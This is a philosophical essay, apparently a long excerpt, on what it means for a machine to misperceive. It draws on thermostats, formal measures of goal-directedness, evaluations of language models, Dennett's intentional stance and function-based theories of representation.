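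It is doubtful whether the robot uses feedback. After a shot, it rolls on whether or not the blue has gone, so a single shot resembles the frog's strike. Over many visits to the same room, however, it will fire again at whatever blue remains, and the reading will gradually fall. The robot therefore looks more like a control system to someone who watches it for a month than to someone who sees one shot. The result also depends on the laser. If the beam is too weak to mark cloth, the same program controls nothing. That doesn't prove much about the program, since a thermostat would also fail the test if its heater were too weak to warm the room.

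If the robot passes, the test has found a goal, but not one that makes the shot at a yellow object a mistake.

### A thermostat and a candle

A thermostat shows this more clearly because we can put numbers on it. Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20°C on a cold day and lights a candle beside its sensor. The candle keeps the sensor 5°C warmer than the room but hardly warms the room itself. The thermostat runs the heater according to its error signal, the difference between the set temperature and the sensor's temperature:

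error signal = 20 − sensor temperature = 20 − (room temperature + 5)

The signal is zero when the room is at 15°C, so the room settles there while the sensor reads 20°C, apart from small swings as the heater switches on and off. The control loop registers no error, but an onlooker with a thermometer measures an error of five degrees.

The onlooker could mean either that the room is five degrees colder than the owner wanted or that the sensor is five degrees warmer than the room. These happen to be equal once the room has settled, but they can come apart (all figures are in °C):

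| Situation | Room | Sensor | Error signal | Room below 20 by | Sensor above room by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A window has let in cold air, no candle | 17 | 17 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Someone has just lit the candle | 20 | 25 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| The candle is lit and the room has settled | 15 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Only the last column measures perceptual error, and it does so only if the sensor's temperature is supposed to indicate the room's. With the window open, the thermostat has a large error signal but no perceptual error. When someone lights the candle, the room is as warm as the owner wants, but the error signal drops to −5 and the heater stays off. The room then cools until the error signal reaches zero, while the perceptual error remains at five degrees.

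The candle is also the kind of disturbance the test requires. Unopposed, it would have kept the sensor at 25°C, but the sensor returned to 20°C while the room cooled by five degrees. So the thermostat controls its sensor's temperature very well. If it has beliefs, as the computer scientist John McCarthy thought even thermostats do, one could say it falsely believes the room is warm enough. But the loop never compares the sensor's temperature with the room's, so its error signal cannot reflect that mistake.

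### Three formal measures

The control test needs a physical variable that one can push around. More recent measures apply to anything that chooses between actions, including software.

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculate whether a system's behaviour is easier to predict as that of an "agent" or a "device". A device description states which output follows which input. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. If the two kinds of description start out equally likely, then

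P(agent | behaviour) = M_g ÷ (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the average probability that the agent descriptions gave to the observed outputs, and M_d is the same for the device descriptions.

Their test case is a triangle that moves around a grid containing red, green, blue and magenta balloons. There are four agent descriptions, one for each balloon. In a device description, the next move depends only on the last move and on what is in the cell ahead. Suppose the triangle takes ten steps in a straight line over empty cells, and each step is the single best move for reaching the red balloon and a bad move for reaching any other. Under their formulas, M_g is about 1/44 and M_d is 1/286, so the probability that the triangle is an agent is 87%. If a wall forces the triangle to turn after five steps, a device description needs separate rules for moving along the corridor, meeting the wall and moving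 off in the new direction. M_d then falls to 1/7,840, and the probability that the triangle is an agent rises above 99%.

Orseau and colleagues call this probability subjective because it depends on which descriptions the observer considers and on the prior probability of each. They treat a thermostat as a borderline case because "heat when it's cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. In the grid experiments, any move that isn't best for the real layout counts as a random slip. A triangle that headed purposefully for the wrong place because it had misperceived the layout would look like a careless agent or a device.

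Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this approach considers only what a system actually does, so a rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly might seem to be trying to stop the water. They propose that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. The rock doesn't meet this definition because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

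Their example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. If the experimenter changes q to 0.1, left becomes the better choice. A mouse that switches to the left when it learns of the change counts as an agent. The definition also requires changes to how the mouse's choice affects its position. If p became 0.25, so that the mouse usually slid the wrong way, it should again learn to choose left.

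Under this definition, a thermostat by itself is not an agent. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room got cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. This reasoning fits Alexander's claim that the goal of destroying blue things belonged to the Department of Homeland Security. Kenton and colleagues say that most systems trained by trial and error are also not agents once training has ended, although the training process is.

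The definition requires the system to be aware of the change. If the cheese moves and the mouse still goes right, the mouse may have no interest in cheese, or it may not know the cheese has moved. Kenton and colleagues deal with this by letting the mouse learn over repeated trials. An experimenter who can't be sure the mouse has learned needs to know what it believes before concluding anything about what it wants.

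MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace this yes-or-no verdict with a score. They also criticise Kenton and colleagues' method for assuming in advance that some variables represent what the agent values. Their own score is the extent to which a hypothesis about a system's goal improves predictions of its behaviour. For one decision between n possible actions, it is

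score = max over β of the average of log₂[p_β(action) ÷ (1/n)]

Here p_β is the prediction for a system that tends to choose actions with higher expected value for the supposed goal, and β is the strength of that tendency. The average is over the actions the system actually takes. A system that acts at random scores zero, because the hypothesis predicts its actions no better than guessing would.

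For instance, a mouse that can see the cheese and runs towards it 80% of the time scores 0.8 × log₂(1.6) + 0.2 × log₂(0.4), or about 0.28 bits. If it always runs towards the cheese, it scores one bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions. Now suppose the mouse wants the cheese but wears goggles that swap left and right, so it always runs the wrong way. It then scores a full bit for the goal of *avoiding* cheese. The score correctly measures how predictable the mouse is, but it doesn't show that the mouse has misperceived anything.

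### Results on language models

When a system fails at a task, it may lack the ability or it may not be using the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these by comparing a model's performance with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

GD = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

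If random choices would produce a 14 cm tower and full use of the model's abilities would produce an 18 cm one, the model scores (17 − 14) ÷ (18 − 14) = 0.75 for building a 17 cm tower. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it does as well as those abilities allow.

The tasks involved simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one, the model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but the readings were noisy, with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height. For a 10 cm block, one reading is typically out by about 1 cm, and the average of ten readings by about 0.3 cm. The researchers also tested how well the model could estimate the height of a single block, then simulated how high a tower it would build if it measured every block that carefully. Other tasks required the model to divide the blocks into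 two towers of nearly equal height, to build those towers despite random disruptions and distracting text, or to do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all well behind today's models. Each model did each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the data were consistent with both being fully goal-directed. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

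The models might have fallen short of what their measured abilities predicted because long conversations can make a model perform worse. To test this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they managed the whole task on their own, which suggests that conversation length doesn't fully explain the shortfall. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the predicted level. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is some evidence that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task.

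A model that acts on a single noisy reading often misjudges the block's height. This perceptual error is avoidable, so it lowers the model's score. Equally large errors do not count against a model that cannot measure any better. The score therefore treats some perceptual errors differently from a lack of effort, assuming that models try their hardest on the short tasks.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied one model, GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released in 2025. The model received a full text map of a grid and had to reach a goal square. The grids measured from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and ranged from open floors to mazes. The study used ten grids for each of 30 combinations of size and wall density, and the model tried each grid ten times.

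On average, 97.3% of the model's moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. The figure was 100% on open floors and 66.6% in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When the model needed a key to open a door on its way, it succeeded every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

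They also trained a probe to read a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the probe's map. This suggests that some failures came from a wrong picture of the grid rather than weak pursuit of the goal. However, the share was 88.4% on grids with few walls, where the model made few mistakes, and only 37.4% in full mazes, where it made many. Some matches will also be luck, because there are only four possible moves. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than they fitted the probe's single best map.

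### What a high score leaves open

A high score on Everitt and colleagues' measure shows that a model uses most of its abilities for the goal in its prompt, but not that it has no other goals. A low score is also ambiguous. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to give short answers and finish promptly, which would discourage repeated measurements. A model that took only one measurement might then be very effectively pursuing the goal of a short, prompt answer.

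Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They find conceptual and technical faults in MacDermott and colleagues' definition, and argue that looking for goals inside a model has problems of its own. An experimenter does have to choose which goals to test, but how well each chosen goal predicts the behaviour is not a matter of opinion.

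A more serious difficulty is that two goals can predict the behaviour equally well. Without a candle, "keep the sensor at 20°C" and "keep the room at 20°C" predict the same actions by the thermostat, so they get the same score. The same can happen when a trained agent learns a goal that matches the intended one only in the situations it was trained on. For the thermostat, lighting the candle seems to show which goal it has. When the room is at 17°C, the heater is off, as the sensor goal predicts, whereas the room goal predicts that it will be on.

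But an observer can still maintain that the thermostat's goal is to control the room's temperature by adding that it believes the room is five degrees warmer than it is. This explanation predicts every action just as well, but it counts as a mistake about the room what the other explanation counts as success at controlling the sensor. Few people would insist on it for a thermostat, because the simpler explanation, that the goal is to control the sensor's reading, is enough.

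## Dennett's view: error as part of the best interpretation

Daniel Dennett thinks choosing between explanations, as people do with the thermostat and the candle, is all there is to finding out what a system believes. On his view, a machine has made a perceptual error if the description that best predicts its behaviour, for a reasonable amount of work, includes a false belief about its surroundings.

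### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Someone playing chess against a computer can try to predict its next move in three ways. The physical stance means using the laws of physics to calculate what the circuits will do. The design stance means reading the program and assuming the machine will run it properly. The intentional stance means treating the computer as a rational player that wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and looking for its best move.

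An interpreter who takes the intentional stance toward a system asks what it ought to believe, given what it has been able to sense, and what it ought to want, given its needs or purpose. The interpreter then predicts that the system will do whatever would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true.

Such predictions are rough. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, estimates that the intentional stance usually rules out only ninety per cent of legal chess moves, which would leave about three out of thirty. The physical stance is more reliable, but its calculations are usually too difficult to carry out.

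An interpreter may need to attribute error when a system that has been behaving sensibly stops doing so. Suppose a chess computer plays well for thirty moves, then puts its queen where a bishop can take it for nothing. It is usually better to keep attributing the goal of winning to the computer, and add that it has overlooked the bishop, than to stop treating it as a player. Attributing this oversight is justified if it improves later predictions, for instance if the computer keeps leaving pieces in that bishop's path.

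Dennett claims that anything whose behaviour the method predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025, *AI Wellbeing*). Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call views of this kind interpretationism. On a stronger version, believing something consists in being interpretable as believing it, so behaviour grounds the belief. A weaker version holds only that believing something and being interpretable as believing it always go together.

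### Why Dennett thinks the patterns are real

Dennett uses an example about printed dots to answer the worry that a belief may seem a convenient fiction if an interpreter adds it to improve predictions. A printer fills a window with ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, so thick vertical bars appear. Sending a copy dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the printer got nine dots wrong, one could instead send the rule and a list of the nine exceptions. Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 positions, which is enough to identify any one dot, so the list takes 90 bits and the rule adds only a little more.

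Dennett holds that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a dot-by-dot list, even if nobody has thought of that description. Creatures with other senses or interests might notice different patterns in the same dots. But nobody can find a pattern in a truly random scatter of dots, because it has no description shorter than the list.

His other example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells invented by the mathematician John Conway. At each tick, a cell with exactly three "on" neighbours is on, a cell with exactly two stays as it was, and every other cell is off. This rule determines everything that happens. Some five-cell shapes, known as gliders, move diagonally across the grid, and in principle one can build a computer out of gliders and similar shapes, though it might need about ten trillion cells. If the computer were playing chess against itself, an observer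 who knew only the rule could predict it perfectly, but only by calculating the states of trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. An observer who realised that it was playing chess could work out white's best move in her head, and would often predict the move correctly.

Someone who refuses to mention chess therefore has to do vastly more work to predict the same events, and in practice cannot predict them. The same is true of people. We can easily predict that a man will duck if we throw a brick at him, but it would be hard to predict this by tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from his eye to his muscles. Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are useful in physics even though they are not physical parts of anything. One could define "Dennett's lost sock centre" just as precisely, from the positions of every sock he has ever lost,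 but it would be useless for prediction. Dennett also remarks that astrologers, who claim to see patterns in people's lives, only get rich by selling those patterns and never by betting on them.

This is a good answer to the charge of fiction. It also separates Dennett from those who locate error in an observer's expectations, because whether a prediction comes true doesn't depend on what an observer expects. It doesn't show that a system contains a separate internal state for each belief, but Dennett thinks a system can have beliefs without such states. The philosopher Jerry Fodor disagreed, holding that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that match them.

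### Does a thermostat have beliefs?

If successful prediction is enough for belief, some very simple machines may have beliefs. John McCarthy accepted this in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He attributed three possible beliefs to a thermostat, that the room is too cold, too hot or all right, and one goal, that the room should be all right. He attributed no other beliefs to it, and none about itself.

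McCarthy knew that we can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it. He argued that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us predict, understand or repair the machine. We can check the ascription against the thermostat's known mechanism before using the method on machines we understand less well. He compared including thermostats to counting zero and one as numbers, although we would not need a number system if we only dealt with sets that small.

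John Searle replied in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so any theory that credits thermostats with beliefs must be false. Real beliefs can be strong or weak, rational or superstitious, and Searle saw nothing like this in a thermostat. He thought we say that an automatic door "knows" when to open only because we treat our tools as extensions of our own purposes.

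Searle starts from a claim that McCarthy denied, so his argument is unlikely to persuade anyone on McCarthy's side. But the candle example raises a difficulty for McCarthy, since we can predict the thermostat beside it without mentioning beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that interpretationists like Dennett can exclude such cases by requiring that talk of beliefs explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact.

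Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, turns this into a rule, the "unity condition". We may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if doing so unites episodes that have nothing simpler in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. A single trigger produces a single response, so attributing beliefs adds nothing to the explanation. Now suppose another animal runs, swims or climbs in response to various smells and sounds, and usually ends up with food. The episodes share only the fact that the animal did something likely to get it food, so Bennett thinks we may say that it wants food and believes this is how to get it.

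The blue-firing robot resembles the sea creature, so by Bennett's rule it has no beliefs and its shot at a yellow object is not a perceptual error. Bennett allows that the condition comes in degrees. A robot that found blue uniforms using sight, radio messages and laundry records would be a much better candidate for having beliefs.

### The vending machine

Dennett's best-known example of machine error is an American drinks machine, which is not much more complicated than a thermostat. In *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) describe how the machine enters a state they call Q when someone inserts a quarter. We naturally take Q to mean "this is a US quarter". Sometimes a worthless metal slug also puts the machine into Q, and sometimes the machine rejects a good quarter. We count both as mistakes.

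But a good slug produces Q by the same laws of physics as a quarter does, and nothing in the mechanism makes the quarter the right cause and the slug the wrong one. The machine is a quarter detector rather than a quarter-or-slug detector only because its designers, builders, owners and users want it to accept quarters.

Now suppose someone ships the machine to Panama. The quarter-balboas that Panama issued between 1966 and 1984 look different from US quarters, but American mints struck them from the same stock, so standard vending machines could not tell them apart. The machine goes into the same physical state as before for all the same objects, but which of these count as mistakes has changed:

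| Object that puts the machine into the state | In the United States | In Panama |
|---|---|---|
| US quarter | correct | mistake |
| Panamanian quarter-balboa | mistake | correct |
| Metal slug | mistake | mistake |

The point at which the meaning of the machine's acceptances changes is not obvious. The machine might have a counter that reached 1,435,792 in the United States and keeps counting in Panama, but we can hardly infer from this what the next acceptance means. Dennett answers that it depends on why the machine is there. If the local Pepsi franchise chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, the first one it accepts is already a correct identification. If it arrived by accident, the first acceptance means nothing, and later ones acquire a meaning once people start relying on the machine.

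A machine built for Panama could be identical inside, so an engineer could not tell by inspecting it which coin the state stands for. Dennett concludes that there is no fact about what the state means beyond how the machine works, where it came from and what people use it for.

Most philosophers would accept this about a vending machine. They say it has only *derived* intentionality ("intentionality" is the technical term for being about something). Its states are about coins because people use them that way. Many of them hold that human thoughts have *original* intentionality, which does not come from anyone else's purposes.

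### From coins to people

Dennett rejects the idea of original intentionality. He asks us to imagine sleeping in a refrigerated capsule until the year 2401, protected by a giant robot we have built. The robot can find energy, avoid danger, learn from its errors and bargain with other robots. If artefacts have only derived intentionality, so does this robot, however clever it is. But if living things are survival machines for their genes, as the biologist Richard Dawkins described them, then we are in the robot's position, with natural selection as our designer, and our intentionality is derived too. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, quotes Dennett's remark that a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic intentionality than one on paper.

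The human counterpart of the trip to Panama is a man called Jones, who travels to a planet where "schmorses" look almost exactly like horses and sees one through a window. Dennett's opponents say that Jones must falsely believe he is seeing a horse, truly believe he is seeing a schmorse, or be too disoriented to believe either, and that the answer does not depend on anyone's interpretation. Dennett thinks there may be no answer, just as with the coins.

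Nanay argues that natural selection cannot play the part that Dennett gives it. A programmer's design is enough to explain why a computer's function is to do a certain calculation. For selection to explain the functions of human minds in the same way, the fact that it favoured them for doing something must be enough to explain why doing it is their function.

Some philosophers of biology, notably Elliott Sober, doubt that selection explains an organism's traits at all. On their view, a cat has sharp teeth because a mutation arose in some ancestor and the cat inherited it. The death of blunt-toothed relatives explains why blunt teeth became rare, but not why this cat has sharp ones. Karen Neander replies that repeated rounds of selection help explain such traits. Nanay does not settle the dispute, but points out that Dennett needs Neander to be right.

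Nanay's other objection would remain even then. If my heart has the function of pumping blood because selection favoured earlier hearts for doing so, we need some way of telling which earlier organs were hearts. We cannot say that hearts are the organs whose function is to pump blood, because function is what we are trying to explain. We cannot identify them by shape, since a fish's heart differs from a bird's and a malformed heart is still a heart. Common descent does not work either, because the genes for an eagle's wing are copies of those for the foreleg of some ancient amphibian, but a wing is not a foreleg. Counting only recent ancestors would exclude the foreleg, but it would also exclude the amphibian's eyes, which we do want to classify with the eagle's. The relevant difference is that forelimbs acquired a new function while eyes kept theirs, so the explanation is circular again.

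Nanay concludes only that Dennett's argument for the symmetry fails, not that computers cannot think, or even that their intentionality differs from ours. His objection would also be a problem for other theories that derive function from past selection.

It weakens the claim that error belongs to the best interpretation less, because that claim does not need a designer. Bennett points out that people ascribed beliefs to one another for centuries before anyone had thought of evolution. He describes an animal that catches flies but sometimes snaps up a piece of bark blowing past. We could say that it always believes it is catching a fly and is sometimes wrong, or that it believes it is catching something small and dark and is always right. To decide between these, Bennett suggests looking at what else the animal does. If it catches flies in several other ways but passes up every other chance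 to eat bark, it evidently wants flies and mistook the bark for one.

Bennett also thinks the vending machine is a poor guide to people and animals because it has no goal of its own. It does nothing to get coins into itself. If its goal were to get rid of bottles, a quarter-balboa would serve as well as a quarter. So we can accept that there is no fact about which coins it mistakes without expecting the same to be true of an animal that pursues food in many ways.

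### Language models and quasi-beliefs

Language models behave in far more varied ways than thermostats or vending machines, and some philosophers have applied interpretationism to them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss language agents, which combine a language model with a memory for observations and a procedure for making plans. One of these agents, in the simulated town of Smallville, had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into the plan. These conversations have little in common apart from the party, so the agent seems to meet Bennett's condition. It could also have false beliefs. If someone added to its memory a false report that the venue had burned down, it would presumably move the party, and the natural explanation would be that it believed the report.

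Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their thesis that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", on a par with humans. Cappelen and Dever start from ordinary descriptions of what ChatGPT does, such as answering questions and making suggestions. They argue that answering a question requires knowledge, that knowledge requires belief, and that action requires intention. They take ChatGPT's invented facts to show that it is fallible, as people are, not that it lacks beliefs. They treat behaviour as evidence of mental states, so they can accept much of what Dennett says about prediction without agreeing that it settles what a belief is.

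Their argument depends heavily on the premise that ChatGPT answers questions in the sense that requires knowledge, which someone who doubts that it has beliefs will also doubt. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that outputs have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have these intentions. If they are right, a chatbot's sentences are neither true nor false, at least when taken as its own assertions.

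David Chalmers avoids this dispute in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025) by introducing the term "quasi-belief". He argues that we can understand language models as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. On his definition, a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the corresponding belief. Behaviour therefore grounds quasi-beliefs by definition, but the definition leaves open whether any of them are real beliefs.

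Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned its users' statements into questions, could be said to have a quasi-desire to know more about them. To Congdon, the difference between ELIZA and a modern language model does not feel like a matter of degree. Chalmers could partly reply that ELIZA does almost nothing with the answers to its questions, so an interpreter who expected it to would soon be proved wrong. But Congdon also thinks that philosophers must eventually say which quasi-beliefs are beliefs, and this seems right for perceptual error. If a robot has a false quasi-belief about an object, we can predict its behaviour, but we have not yet said whether it has misperceived anything.

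In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to desires, asking which desires make the best sense of what the system does. Lederman and Mahowald explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) that, on this approach, attitudes depend on patterns in a system's overall behaviour and require no particular internal states. The right desires are not easy to identify. A chatbot that repeats a popular misconception may want to help the user and believe the misconception, or it may only be producing the sort of text that usually comes next.

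Observing more behaviour could help decide between these interpretations if the behaviour is consistent enough. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether language models' outputs are consistent enough for goals to be their best explanation. They found the models' play in simple games suggestive but the evidence inconclusive. Models have improved a great deal since then, but philosophers still disagree. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the continuing disputes to deep disagreements about language and cognition, which better performance may do little to resolve.

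### How much error can an interpretation allow?

The intentional stance assumes that a system is mostly rational, but it must still leave room for error. Bennett observes that if an animal could never be wrong or ignorant about anything, we would learn no more from "it believes that there is food here" than from "there is food here".

There is also an upper limit, which we can work out from Dennett's test for real patterns. Suppose a robot makes a long series of choices between two actions, each equally common. Recording them one by one takes one bit per choice. If an interpretation predicts the choices but is wrong a fraction *e* of the time, at random, it saves

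1 + *e* log₂ *e* + (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*) bits per choice.

The saving per choice is 0.53 bits when one prediction in ten is wrong, 0.19 bits when one in four is wrong, and zero when half are wrong. Over 1,000 choices, an interpretation that is wrong a quarter of the time saves about 190 bits, so it is worth using only if stating it takes fewer bits than that. There is therefore no fixed error rate at which we should stop ascribing beliefs, and a simple interpretation can be wrong more often than a complicated one and still be worth using.

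Systematic errors make a system much less difficult to interpret than random ones do. With the colour-inverting lens on, the blue-firing robot keeps shooting the wrong objects, but an interpreter who assumes that it sees yellow things as blue can predict every shot. A system could be wrong about colour for its whole existence and still be easy to interpret and rational in its actions, given what it took the objects to be.

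An interpretation becomes less credible when every failure needs its own excuse. Dennett gives the example of someone who insists that a woman didn't believe a gun was loaded, because she thought the bullets were chocolates in foil, and that this fantasy occurred to her because of something else again. Each addition explains away one awkward fact and predicts nothing new. But there is no exact number of excuses that is too many, and Dennett accepts that interpreters with different needs may stop at different points. Someone who must predict quickly may choose a simple interpretation that often fails over a complicated one that rarely does.

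### When two interpretations predict equally well

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones use different schemes to interpret a woman called Ella. The schemes mostly agree, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Brown seems to have understood her better, but Jones may have been right on other occasions when Brown was wrong, such as whether she would order the steak or the lobster. Over the long run they might do equally well, with no pattern in their failures that would help either improve. Dennett thinks there would then be two equally real patterns in Ella's behaviour, and no further fact about which of them gave her real beliefs.

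The philosopher Donald Davidson, whose view is close to Dennett's, compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which record the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett thinks this makes the disagreement look too harmless, because Brown and Jones expect different things of Ella, while switching temperature scales doesn't change what weather anyone expects.

Dennett mentions a similar case in which two people agree on everything a machine will do but take it to be running different programs. Each thinks the machine occasionally makes errors, but they disagree about which outputs are errors. Dennett says the question of which program it is really running has no answer. This is close to Kripke's problem about addition and quaddition. Kripke's argument suggests asking the designer, but for Dennett the designer's intentions are open to interpretation in the same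 way.

The blue-firing robot with its lens on can also be interpreted in two ways, and it sees yellow things as blue on only one of these interpretations. If the two were equally simple and matched everything the robot would do in any circumstances, on Dennett's view there would be no fact about whether it had misperceived the yellow object. This is easy to accept for a robot with such a short program, but harder for Jones at his window, who will probably insist that he knows what he thinks he is looking at. Dennett would take Jones's word as very good evidence, but an interpreter would still have to interpret it.

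His conclusion applies only when two interpretations fit equally well and no further behaviour would decide between them. If they merely fit the behaviour observed so far, there may well be a fact about whether the machine misperceived something, which the observer could discover with a further test.

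## The view that error is a failure of an internal state's function

Internalists reject Dennett's conclusion that there is sometimes no fact about whether a machine has misperceived something. They hold that the answer depends on what one of the machine's internal states means, and that this meaning doesn't depend on who is observing the machine. They then have to explain how a physical state can mean anything, and their most developed explanations appeal to function. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood. Similarly, a brain state might have the function of occurring when a horse is present, and keep that function when a cow triggers it at night.

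### Why a state must be able to be false

Suppose a state represents only cats. If a dog triggers it, the state must count as wrong about the dog, since otherwise it would represent dogs too. So saying that a state represents only cats implies that it could be wrong. This is why many philosophers think that nothing can represent unless it can also misrepresent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its entry on teleological theories.

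Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, similarly conclude that a representation must be able to occur without the thing it represents. They use the example of a row of dominoes in which the first tile knocks over the second, which knocks over the third. We could say that the second tile's fall "represents" the first tile's fall to the third, but this explains nothing, because the second tile's fall already contains whatever effect the first one had. Because a representation can occur without its object, people can remember absent things and plan for future ones, and a piece of rope can make someone think of a snake.

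### The cow at night

The simplest theory is that a state means whatever it carries information about, as tree rings carry information about a tree's age. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several fields use the word "represent", reports that many machine-learning researchers use it in roughly this sense.

The standard counterexample involves someone who looks out of a window at night, sees a cow and takes it for a horse. Call the brain state involved H. Suppose that out of every 100 occurrences of H, horses cause 95 and cows at night cause the other five. Then

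P(horse | H) = 0.95

P(horse or cow at night | H) = 1

H is a better indicator of "horse or cow at night" than of "horse". If H means whatever it indicates best, it means "horse or cow at night". The animal outside is one of those, so the person has made no mistake. Any other cause of a false H, such as a horse-shaped bush, would also become part of H's meaning. This is the disjunction problem, named after the "or". Collecting more data does not help, because the wider description always fits at least as well as the narrower one.

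Someone who replies that only good conditions, such as daylight, fix what H means must say which conditions are good without describing them as the ones in which people get it right.

Measuring the amount of information doesn't help either. Baker and colleagues describe someone who wears prism glasses that flip the image and so reaches left for an object on the right. This person's visual states carry as much information about the object's location as anyone else's. The same is true of the blue-firing robot with its colour-inverting lens on.

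Researchers can restore the idea of error by naming a task. Suppose a brain area responds both to faces and to electrical sockets that look like faces. If its task is to identify people, it misrepresents the sockets. But Baker and colleagues point out that the researcher has chosen the task, and two researchers who choose differently have no way to settle which task is right. Theories of function are attempts to find a task the system has regardless of what researchers choose.

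### Dretske and the magnetic bacteria

The philosopher Fred Dretske made an influential attempt to explain error this way in "Misrepresentation" (1986). In his strict sense of "indicate", one event indicates another only if, under the right background conditions, the first guarantees the second. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor as long as only visitors ring doorbells. In Dretske's example, it would stop doing so if squirrels began ringing doorbells made of nuts. Nothing can indicate falsely in this sense, but something whose *function* is to indicate can fail to do so.

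Dretske tested this view on the example of ocean bacteria that oxygen kills. They contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and steer them down towards sediment without oxygen. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. Whether this apparent case of natural misrepresentation is a real one depends on how we describe the magnets' function. The magnets misrepresent if their function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but they work perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Evolutionary history doesn't seem to settle which description is right, since the magnets indicated where there was no oxygen by indicating the direction of the field.

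A second sense would not be enough to solve this, because if the bacteria could also detect darkness, their state might have the function of indicating "magnetic north or reduced light". Dretske therefore required that a creature be able to keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. No fixed list would then cover all the signals it could use, and those signals would have only the distant condition in common.

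The philosopher Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so every creature's list is finite. The requirement also implies that inborn senses cannot misrepresent anything, which is hard to believe. By 1988 Dretske no longer applied the requirement to all representation. In *Naturalizing Semantics*, Slater argues that the appeal to learning does not establish that misrepresentation is possible.

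### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Jerry Fodor tried to solve the problem without appealing to history. He had devised a function-based theory himself but soon abandoned it. His replacement compares two causal links, one from horses to H and one from cows at night to H. If horses stopped causing H, cows at night would stop too. But if the person bought a better lamp and cows stopped causing H, horses still would. The cow link therefore depends on the horse link and not the other way round, so H means "horse" and is false when a cow causes it.

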